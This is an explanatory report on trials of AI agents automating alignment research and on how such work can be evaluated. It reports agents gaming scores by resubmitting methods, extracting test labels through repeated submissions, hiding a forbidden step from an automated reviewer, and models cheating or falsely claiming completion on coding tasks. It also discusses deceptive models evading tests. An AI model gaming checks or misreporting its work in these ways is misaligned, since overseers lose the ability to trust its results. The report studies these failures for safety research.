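A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents submitted. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these methods but warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a future agent might.

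In another trial, on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised the Petri score directly in this trial, whereas Petri was an independent test in the main experiments. The 65% could therefore overstate the improvement, and it does not cover failures outside the ten.

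Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days, because agents could test far fewer methods.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In an earlier trial, Anthropic gave agents a problem that stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

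performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap, or 0.25.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on a dataset about which of two chat replies is better. They worked a combined 800 hours, cost about $18,000, and reached a final score of 0.97. For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23.

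The comparison between agents and people is also uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The trial shows that agents can make a great deal of progress on such a problem for $18,000, but it doesn't show how far a similar human effort would have got.

The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore served as data for choosing between methods, and scores on such data tend to be too high. Some agents also used the feedback to cheat. An agent could learn a correct label by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. Other agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. On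 a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to assess to see which ones worked.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Frequent scores let an agent learn about the test as well as correct its mistakes, but limiting submissions would not easily have solved the problem. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed the cheating only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

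### Whether the methods carried over

Results on other data better indicate what the agents had discovered. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method scored about half as high on coding as on chat, but its coding score was still double the human baseline. The second method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code.

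Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 on the chat dataset, so it was apparently not the method that scored 0.97. The test covered only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, which Wen and colleagues suspect was the reason for the small improvement. The result is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they work at scale.

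The agents also progressed much faster when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion than when all chose freely, because the undirected agents soon converged on similar ideas. Even so, the undirected agents nearly tripled the human score. A fixed sequence of steps made agents worse, since it stopped them from running a small test before committing to a large one. The benefit of vague suggestions is consistent with the August trial, where human ideas gave no advantage. Those ideas were specific proposals for a single run, while these suggestions served to keep nine agents from converging.

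Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. In this trial, that measure gave bad methods bad scores, but Anthropic says most alignment problems are much less neat. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that where people can't reliably judge the work, agents may produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors, and everyone may then be wrongly confident that a model is safe.

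### Greenblatt's small safety projects

In an April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes trying to automate small empirical safety projects that had no such score. He used a program he had written to coordinate several agents, and he chose the projects and judged the results. He reports only his own experience with this set-up, and he doesn't name the projects or count successes and failures.

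At first, his main difficulty was that Claude Opus 4.5 skipped large parts of its assignments. He mostly fixed this with better prompts and coordination. The biggest remaining obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made somewhat bad choices, or thought something was good when it wasn't. Longer instructions don't help much with poor judgement, because an agent that overrates its result has no reason to improve it.

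His system could still complete chunks of fairly straightforward projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. He often compensated for the agents' weak judgement by having them work much more thoroughly. A researcher with good judgement might run the three most informative experiments, while the agents run thirty, many of low value. This works when experiments are cheap and the thirty include the right one. It would be a poor strategy if each experiment cost thousands of dollars, and it can't help if the agents misread the results.

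Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. He argues that judgement transfers poorly between fields, so outside the fields where developers have trained models heavily, it improves mainly through the initial training on large amounts of text. But he also suspects that some apparent stupidity comes from bad incentives in training, which better rewards might fix sooner. He expected that agents would soon be able to automate many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research. His horizons for checkable programming tasks are much longer, at years rather than weeks, which shows how much he thinks good checks help.

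### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further by removing both the automatic score and the narrow target. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble its training data.

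The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing power and full internet access. An original author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables | Main complaints |
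|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Poorly justified data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense writing that hid what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Limited interest and little advantage over earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Some new data and methods, but mostly built on earlier work |
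| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | Reject and strong reject |

In the persona paper, the agent hand-picked the traits it studied, and the reviewer thought one of its measures might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

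The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that the organisers had to fix one fault in the scaffold. The organisers also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers to be easier to read. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

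When those hypotheses ran into trouble, the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and settled for less ambitious ones. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

### Feedback that agents received and did not use well

These agents could get feedback mid-task by sending drafts to an internal AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it noticed that the persona agent had chosen the "friendliest possible case" for its traits.

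The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again with better data, though they had the time and money to start again. Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious and minor faults together, and the agents gave them similar weight. The internal reviews were also too generous. They mostly amounted to a weak rejection, while the experts saw a clear one. One outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

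A reviewer's comment that the data are unconvincing is harder for an agent to use than a failed test. The agent has to think of a better dataset or a different experiment, and it can only check whether it has succeeded by asking another fallible reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. Having the AI reviewers assess some of the human papers too would have tested this.

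Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its own scaffold. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses before scaling one up. It found a suitable real-world dataset, which the earlier agent had mostly worked without, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. The failure was therefore not limited to one model or scaffold, although the second scaffold received less preparation.

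### How much the two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the trial, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. If agents succeeded 30% of the time, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, so the low scores and the detailed logs are more informative than the count of rejections.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check. No person attempted either question in six days for comparison. The original authors had spent months on theirs, so a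 skilled newcomer might also have failed, though perhaps with a more sensible paper.

Even so, the trial is useful to compare with the one on ten alignment failures. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the better results on the alignment failures. Higher spending on model calls probably can't either. The five agents in that trial cost up to about $960 in total over 48 hours, and each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent more than that, or not much less, before stopping with money left. The success criterion could explain the difference in results, but the trials also differed in scaffold, number of agents and how much novelty they demanded.

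Researchers could use existing material to separate novelty from the choice of judge. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper describing each method before it ran. Alignment researchers could grade a sample of these papers alongside the 30 human proposals, without knowing who wrote each one. In a similar comparison, a language model gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. By that measure the agents were about as original as the people, but experts might disagree.

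### Trials since August 2026

The later trials suggest that a clear score isn't enough when a task needs a new idea. In October, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved at most 15% of its performance gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. As in the trial on ten alignment failures, success was a measured gain, but agents could not reach it by refining techniques they already knew. The comparison so far uses a single human paper, which may have been unusually good.

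Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of science in *Into the Unknown* (2026). Nine agents each wrote fifteen follow-up papers, one for each of fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions against a detailed list of criteria in three stages: research integrity, completeness of the submission, and the standard a scientist in the field would expect. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an analysis of the same submissions, 21 passed the first stage and none passed all three.

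The zero is partly due to a strict rule that a paper fails a stage if it misses any criterion that counts. The integrity result is more worrying because that stage covers basic matters, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs. Agents could in principle check that match with a program. To test the automatic grading, Kim and colleagues also gave the original papers' authors three anonymous AI follow-ups each and asked, among other things, whether the follow-ups came close to the quality of their own work.

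*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how humans direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people remained pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This agrees with METR's finding on evaluation design. The researchers also built a test of whether agents can find where a piece of research exploits its scoring, and current agents did poorly.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint on the largest experiment, in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents spend twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing each other's work and discussing it in chat rooms. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Most experiments involved small open models, so other agents could check a result by running its code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication,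 making 32 corrections in all. Maier concludes that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

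## Applying the messiness measurements to alignment research tasks

Kwa and colleagues fitted their messiness score to software tasks. Applying it to alignment tasks gives a rough idea of how much those tasks differ from any that METR measured, and shows what the score leaves out.

### Three alignment tasks and their scores

In one task, an agent trains a small model to agree less often with users' false beliefs. The agent can run a fixed scoring program after every attempt, and its success depends only on that score. In another, the agent designs a test of whether a model says things it knows to be false, and safety researchers decide whether they would rely on the test. In a third, the agent writes an argument, which experts judge, about whether a particular training method could produce a model that hides its aims from its developers.

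The entries below are illustrative judgements that follow Kwa and colleagues' definitions, not METR's labels. Another labeller could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Factor | Lowering a failure rate | Designing a deception test | Arguing about hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provided check | No: a program scores every attempt | Yes: no answer key lists which models deceive | Yes: no program can check the argument |
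| Unclear cause and effect | No: the agent can repeat a run to rule out chance | Yes: a false answer may come from the agent's wording or from the model | No: a draft has no effects to trace |
| Not purely automatic scoring | No | Yes: researchers judge the test | Yes: experts judge the argument |
| Partly hidden scoring | No: the agent knows the metric | Yes: researchers haven't said how they weigh realism against coverage | Yes: experts want different things from an argument |
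| Unstated purpose | No: a method could game the metric, but the grading doesn't check for this | Yes: a test can run perfectly and measure something else | Yes: a valid argument can rest on assumptions that no real training method meets |
| Limited resource | No: training runs are cheap | No: questions to the model are cheap | No |
| Hard to reset | No: the original model is still there | No: the agent can discard a draft | No: the agent can discard a draft |
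| Irreversible mistakes | No: a failed run costs half an hour | No: the agent can rewrite bad cases | No: the agent can rewrite a bad passage |
| Dynamic environment | No | No: the model under test stays the same | No |
| Exploited weaknesses | No | Yes: a deceptive model could recognise a careless test and behave well | No: critics may find flaws, but no opponent acts on them |
| Real-time coordination | No: one run at a time is enough | No | No |
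| Real-life source | Yes: safety researchers do this work | Yes | Yes |
| Information seeking | Yes: the agent can't know in advance how the model will respond to training | Yes: the agent has to see how models react | No: published ideas are enough |
| Novel situation | No: standard methods apply | Yes: the model may be trying to look honest | Yes: the model in question would conceal the evidence |
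| Self-modification | No: the agent trains a different model | Yes: the agent builds itself a tool for questioning models | No |
| Self-improvement | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **2** | **10** | **6** |

The deception test has the least certain total. A labeller who doubted that a model would try to fool the test, and who counted the questioning tool as part of the product, would drop three factors (exploited weaknesses, novel situation and self-modification) and lower the score from 10 to 7. The score would rise to 13 if the model were still in training (a dynamic environment), the agent had to follow several training runs at once (real-time coordination), and test cases could leak permanently into the training data (an irreversible mistake). Since Kwa and colleagues put a good research paper at 9 to 15, both 10 and 13 are plausible scores for alignment research.

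The argument scores only 6, although it is probably the hardest of the three to judge. Five of METR's factors concern feedback and the success criterion, and the argument has four of them. But each counts no more than a practical complication such as real-time coordination, so a task that is hard to judge in nearly every way but has no practical complications gets a middling score.

### Why the 2025 fit can't be extended

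The fitted line gives impossible success rates at high messiness scores, as it did earlier for a score of 12. If excess success is zero at the average score of 3.2, it falls by about 55 percentage points at a score of 10 and about 79 points at a score of 13. An agent expected to succeed half the time based on task length would then have a success rate of −5% at a score of 10 and −29% at a score of 13.

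A different curve avoids impossible values. The time-horizon formula works with the logarithm of the odds of success, and near 50% a fall of 8.1 points is a drop of about 0.32 on that scale. If every factor lowers the log odds by 0.32, the two curves compare as follows:

| Messiness score | Success on the straight line | Success with constant steps in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |
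| 8 (highest measured) | 11% | 17% |
| 10 | −5% | 10% |
| 13 | −29% | 4% |

The two curves nearly match over most of the measured range and diverge beyond it, so METR's data give little reason to prefer one to the other. A third possibility is that extra factors eventually stop mattering, because an agent that already has no way to check its work loses little more when the environment also changes.

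The choice of curve matters a great deal in practice. With the slope from earlier examples (β = 0.86), the log-odds curve makes an agent's time horizon about 13 times shorter at a score of 10 than at the average score. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would then have a horizon of just under an hour on work like the deception test. The estimated slope is also uncertain. With a slope of 4 to 12 points per factor, the straight line would give a fall of 27 to 82 points at a score of 10.

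A score within the measured range isn't safe to use either. The argument's 6 is below METR's maximum of 8, and the line gives it a success rate of 27%. But METR measured only tasks graded by a program, and experts would have to judge the argument. Opponents matter for the deception test, but Kwa and colleagues included only five tasks in which the agent's code had to withstand an adversary.

### Human times when experts disagree

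The regression starts from a success rate predicted by task length, which is based on how long the task took people who succeeded. On the failure-rate task, researchers could set a target score and time how long people take to reach it. For the other two tasks, someone first has to decide which human attempts succeeded.

Suppose four researchers write the argument about hidden aims, taking 20, 30, 60 and 120 hours. One expert accepts only the 20- and 30-hour papers because they get to the point, and another accepts only the 60- and 120-hour papers because they deal with more objections. The geometric mean is about 24 hours for the first expert and 85 hours for the second. For an agent with a 24-hour horizon, the formula predicts 50% success using the first expert's mean and 25% using the second's. The choice of expert alone would move the agent's excess success by 25 points, as much as three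 messiness factors would.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain even when a program scores success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks where no human succeeded and METR used a rough estimate. Counting the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, so these errors affect the trend much less than they affect estimates of the length of task an agent can do today. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

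Nguyen and Fithian estimate difficulty partly from the models' own results, so their method relies less on human completion times, but it still needs a pass or fail for every attempt. For judgement tasks, it may be more practical to stop measuring in hours and have experts compare an agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, as OpenAI did with GDPval. This would produce a preference rate, which could not be plotted on METR's chart but would not require experts to agree on a passing threshold.

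### Failures that pass as successes

On a judgement task, the measured success rate also includes failures that the judges miss. If s is the true success rate and u is the share of failures that go unnoticed, then:

measured success = s + (1 − s) × u

If an agent designs a sound deception test 20% of the time and reviewers miss half of its bad designs, its measured success rate is 60%. On a clean task where it succeeds 55% of the time and a program catches every failure, its measured rate is also 55%. A regression on these two tasks would associate messiness with higher success.

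METR's definitions have a version of the same problem. An unstated purpose counts as a messiness factor only if the grading checks for it. The failure-rate task scores 2, but it would score 4 if a reviewer also checked whether the model had really become more honest. The unstated purpose would then count, and the scoring would no longer be purely automatic. The agent's measured success would probably fall, although its work would be the same.

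In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this problem to be common in alignment research. They worry most about tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and that people systematically misjudge. They also give several reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in an agent's work than in a person's. Training on human approval leaves in the mistakes people don't notice, and agents make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer who checked only the questions would miss it.

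Some agents already misreport their work. The same paper cites developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The researchers could easily detect these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows whether an open research question can be answered.

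People can also make errors when they combine individually sound results. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think people could easily miss such shared assumptions, especially when copies of one model wrote all the papers.

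In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, but researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may find out only after its developer has released it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes researchers can observe safely. None of METR's sixteen factors covers whether outcomes can be observed safely. The closest, irreversible mistakes, concerns mistakes that lower the score on the task rather than cause harm outside it.

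### Empirical and conceptual work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work by whether a clear metric improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the maths is correct. Experiments and formal proofs can't settle questions in conceptual research, so people have to rely on thinking about them.

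Lowering a failure rate is number-go-up work. Designing a deception test is mostly normal science, because researchers can run it on many models and see whether the results make sense, although deciding what counts as deception is conceptual. The argument about hidden aims is almost entirely conceptual. The deception test scores 10 for messiness, the argument 6 and the failure-rate task 2, so the most conceptual task is not the messiest. Messiness also doesn't determine whether a result can be checked, since a large, very messy experiment on several live training runs can still produce data that settle the question, and a short, tidy argument can be impossible to check.

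The boundary is also blurred within tasks. In the LessWrong discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objects that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about tasks that look well defined. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to stage, how to interpret a conversation and how to present the results. Even the failure-rate task involved conceptual work that the agent never saw, because someone had to choose the metric.

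The best evidence that conceptual work will be harder to automate is how people have fared at it. Carlsmith cites philosophy, futurism and some political debates as fields where people have made less clear progress and reached less agreement than in the sciences. If experts can't agree on which arguments are good, developers have trouble rewarding a model for good ones and noticing when it produces bad ones. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work and few experts who could grade new work. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that models grade philosophical arguments less well than people do, which is consistent with this view. But the finding covers only what models can do now and doesn't prove that they can't catch up.

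The human record also covers very different questions. In *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work, and that its answers may depend more on human values. The question of whether a training method could produce hidden aims does have a true answer, even if nobody can find it safely. Poor progress in ethics is therefore weaker evidence about our chances of answering that question than about our chances of deciding which aims a model ought to have.

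Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automation. He thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science, and that companies will spend heavily to solve evaluation problems that delay profitable automation. He adds that these solutions could come too late if AI research speeds up first. In the LessWrong discussion, he accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

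### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Some people expect models to learn judgement from tasks that a program can score. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the view that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will produce skills that generalise to other work.

One piece of evidence that skills carry over from other tasks is that models already write well, although no program can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily recognise good writing, so developers could train on human ratings directly, and the skill need not have carried over. METR's evaluation-design task is a better example because its results are harder to rate. The designs improved within a year, though METR's staff considered none of them useful. But developers may have trained on similar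 work, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement carried over from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's failure to find an acceleration on unusual machine-learning problems suggests that gains don't always spread even between related technical tasks.

A more deliberate approach is to train on a checkable task that closely resembles the one that matters. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where a program can score every prediction, and hope that it becomes better at designing new tests. A model that predicts these results well may have learned what makes other models lie, or only how they behave in those tests. If the tests measure politeness as much as honesty, the model could learn to predict politeness and design more tests with the same flaw.

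Researchers can't measure transfer without a way to grade the task that matters, and they lack one. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research questions that people answered after a model's training data ends. More of these questions would be available for older, weaker models. Researchers could train several copies of an old model on different checkable tasks and see which copy makes the best decisions when it takes over a half-finished project. They could also have non-experts supervise tasks that only experts can grade reliably.

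Either experiment would be informative, but both rely on questions that someone has already answered. Their answers are probably easier to check than those to open questions, just as benchmark tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. Good transfer to answered questions would make transfer to open ones more likely, but would not prove it.

Carlsmith puts more trust in this kind of evidence. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal about how models behave on tasks people can't grade by studying how they behave on tasks people can, provided the models aren't deliberately misleading their developers. That condition is demanding here, because the deception test is meant to find out whether a model is misleading its developers.

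### Turning hard questions into checkable ones

The other hope is to replace the hard question with one that a program can score. The trial on weak-to-strong supervision is the clearest success so far. Anthropic's researchers reduced a very open question, whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves, to a single score, and agents scored far above the best human result. But one of the agents' methods made almost no difference on a production model, so a high score on the substitute may not answer the original question.

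Researchers could treat the argument about hidden aims the same way. They could apply the training method to 50 small models, give each one an opportunity to pursue a hidden aim, and count how many do. An agent could run this experiment, which would score far lower on messiness than the deception test. If none of the 50 models shows a hidden aim, the true rate among such models is probably below 6%, assuming the check would detect one. This result would apply only to small models. Researchers would still have to judge whether a much larger model would behave the same way, which is the part of the original question that developers care about most.

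Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to breaking up hard tasks in general. Methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges one disputed step, assume that the person can judge that step correctly. But experts will disagree about some steps, such as how much an experiment on a small model matters for a large one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that holds in alignment research. Existing methods also have no good way to combine parts that share an uncertainty, as in the example of the ten papers.

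One of their own proposals scores the combining step automatically. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies, and the score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone. People would then have far fewer papers to check. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if the original studies share a mistaken assumption, the highest-scoring new studies will reproduce the mistake.

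Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Agents could run thousands of experiments on which forms of debate help people catch planted errors, or on when skills carry over from one kind of task to another. These experiments have clear scores if researchers plant the errors themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to find them. The share of planted mistakes that reviewers miss would estimate u in the formula above. This estimate would probably be too low for real research, because agents may make mistakes that nobody would think of planting.
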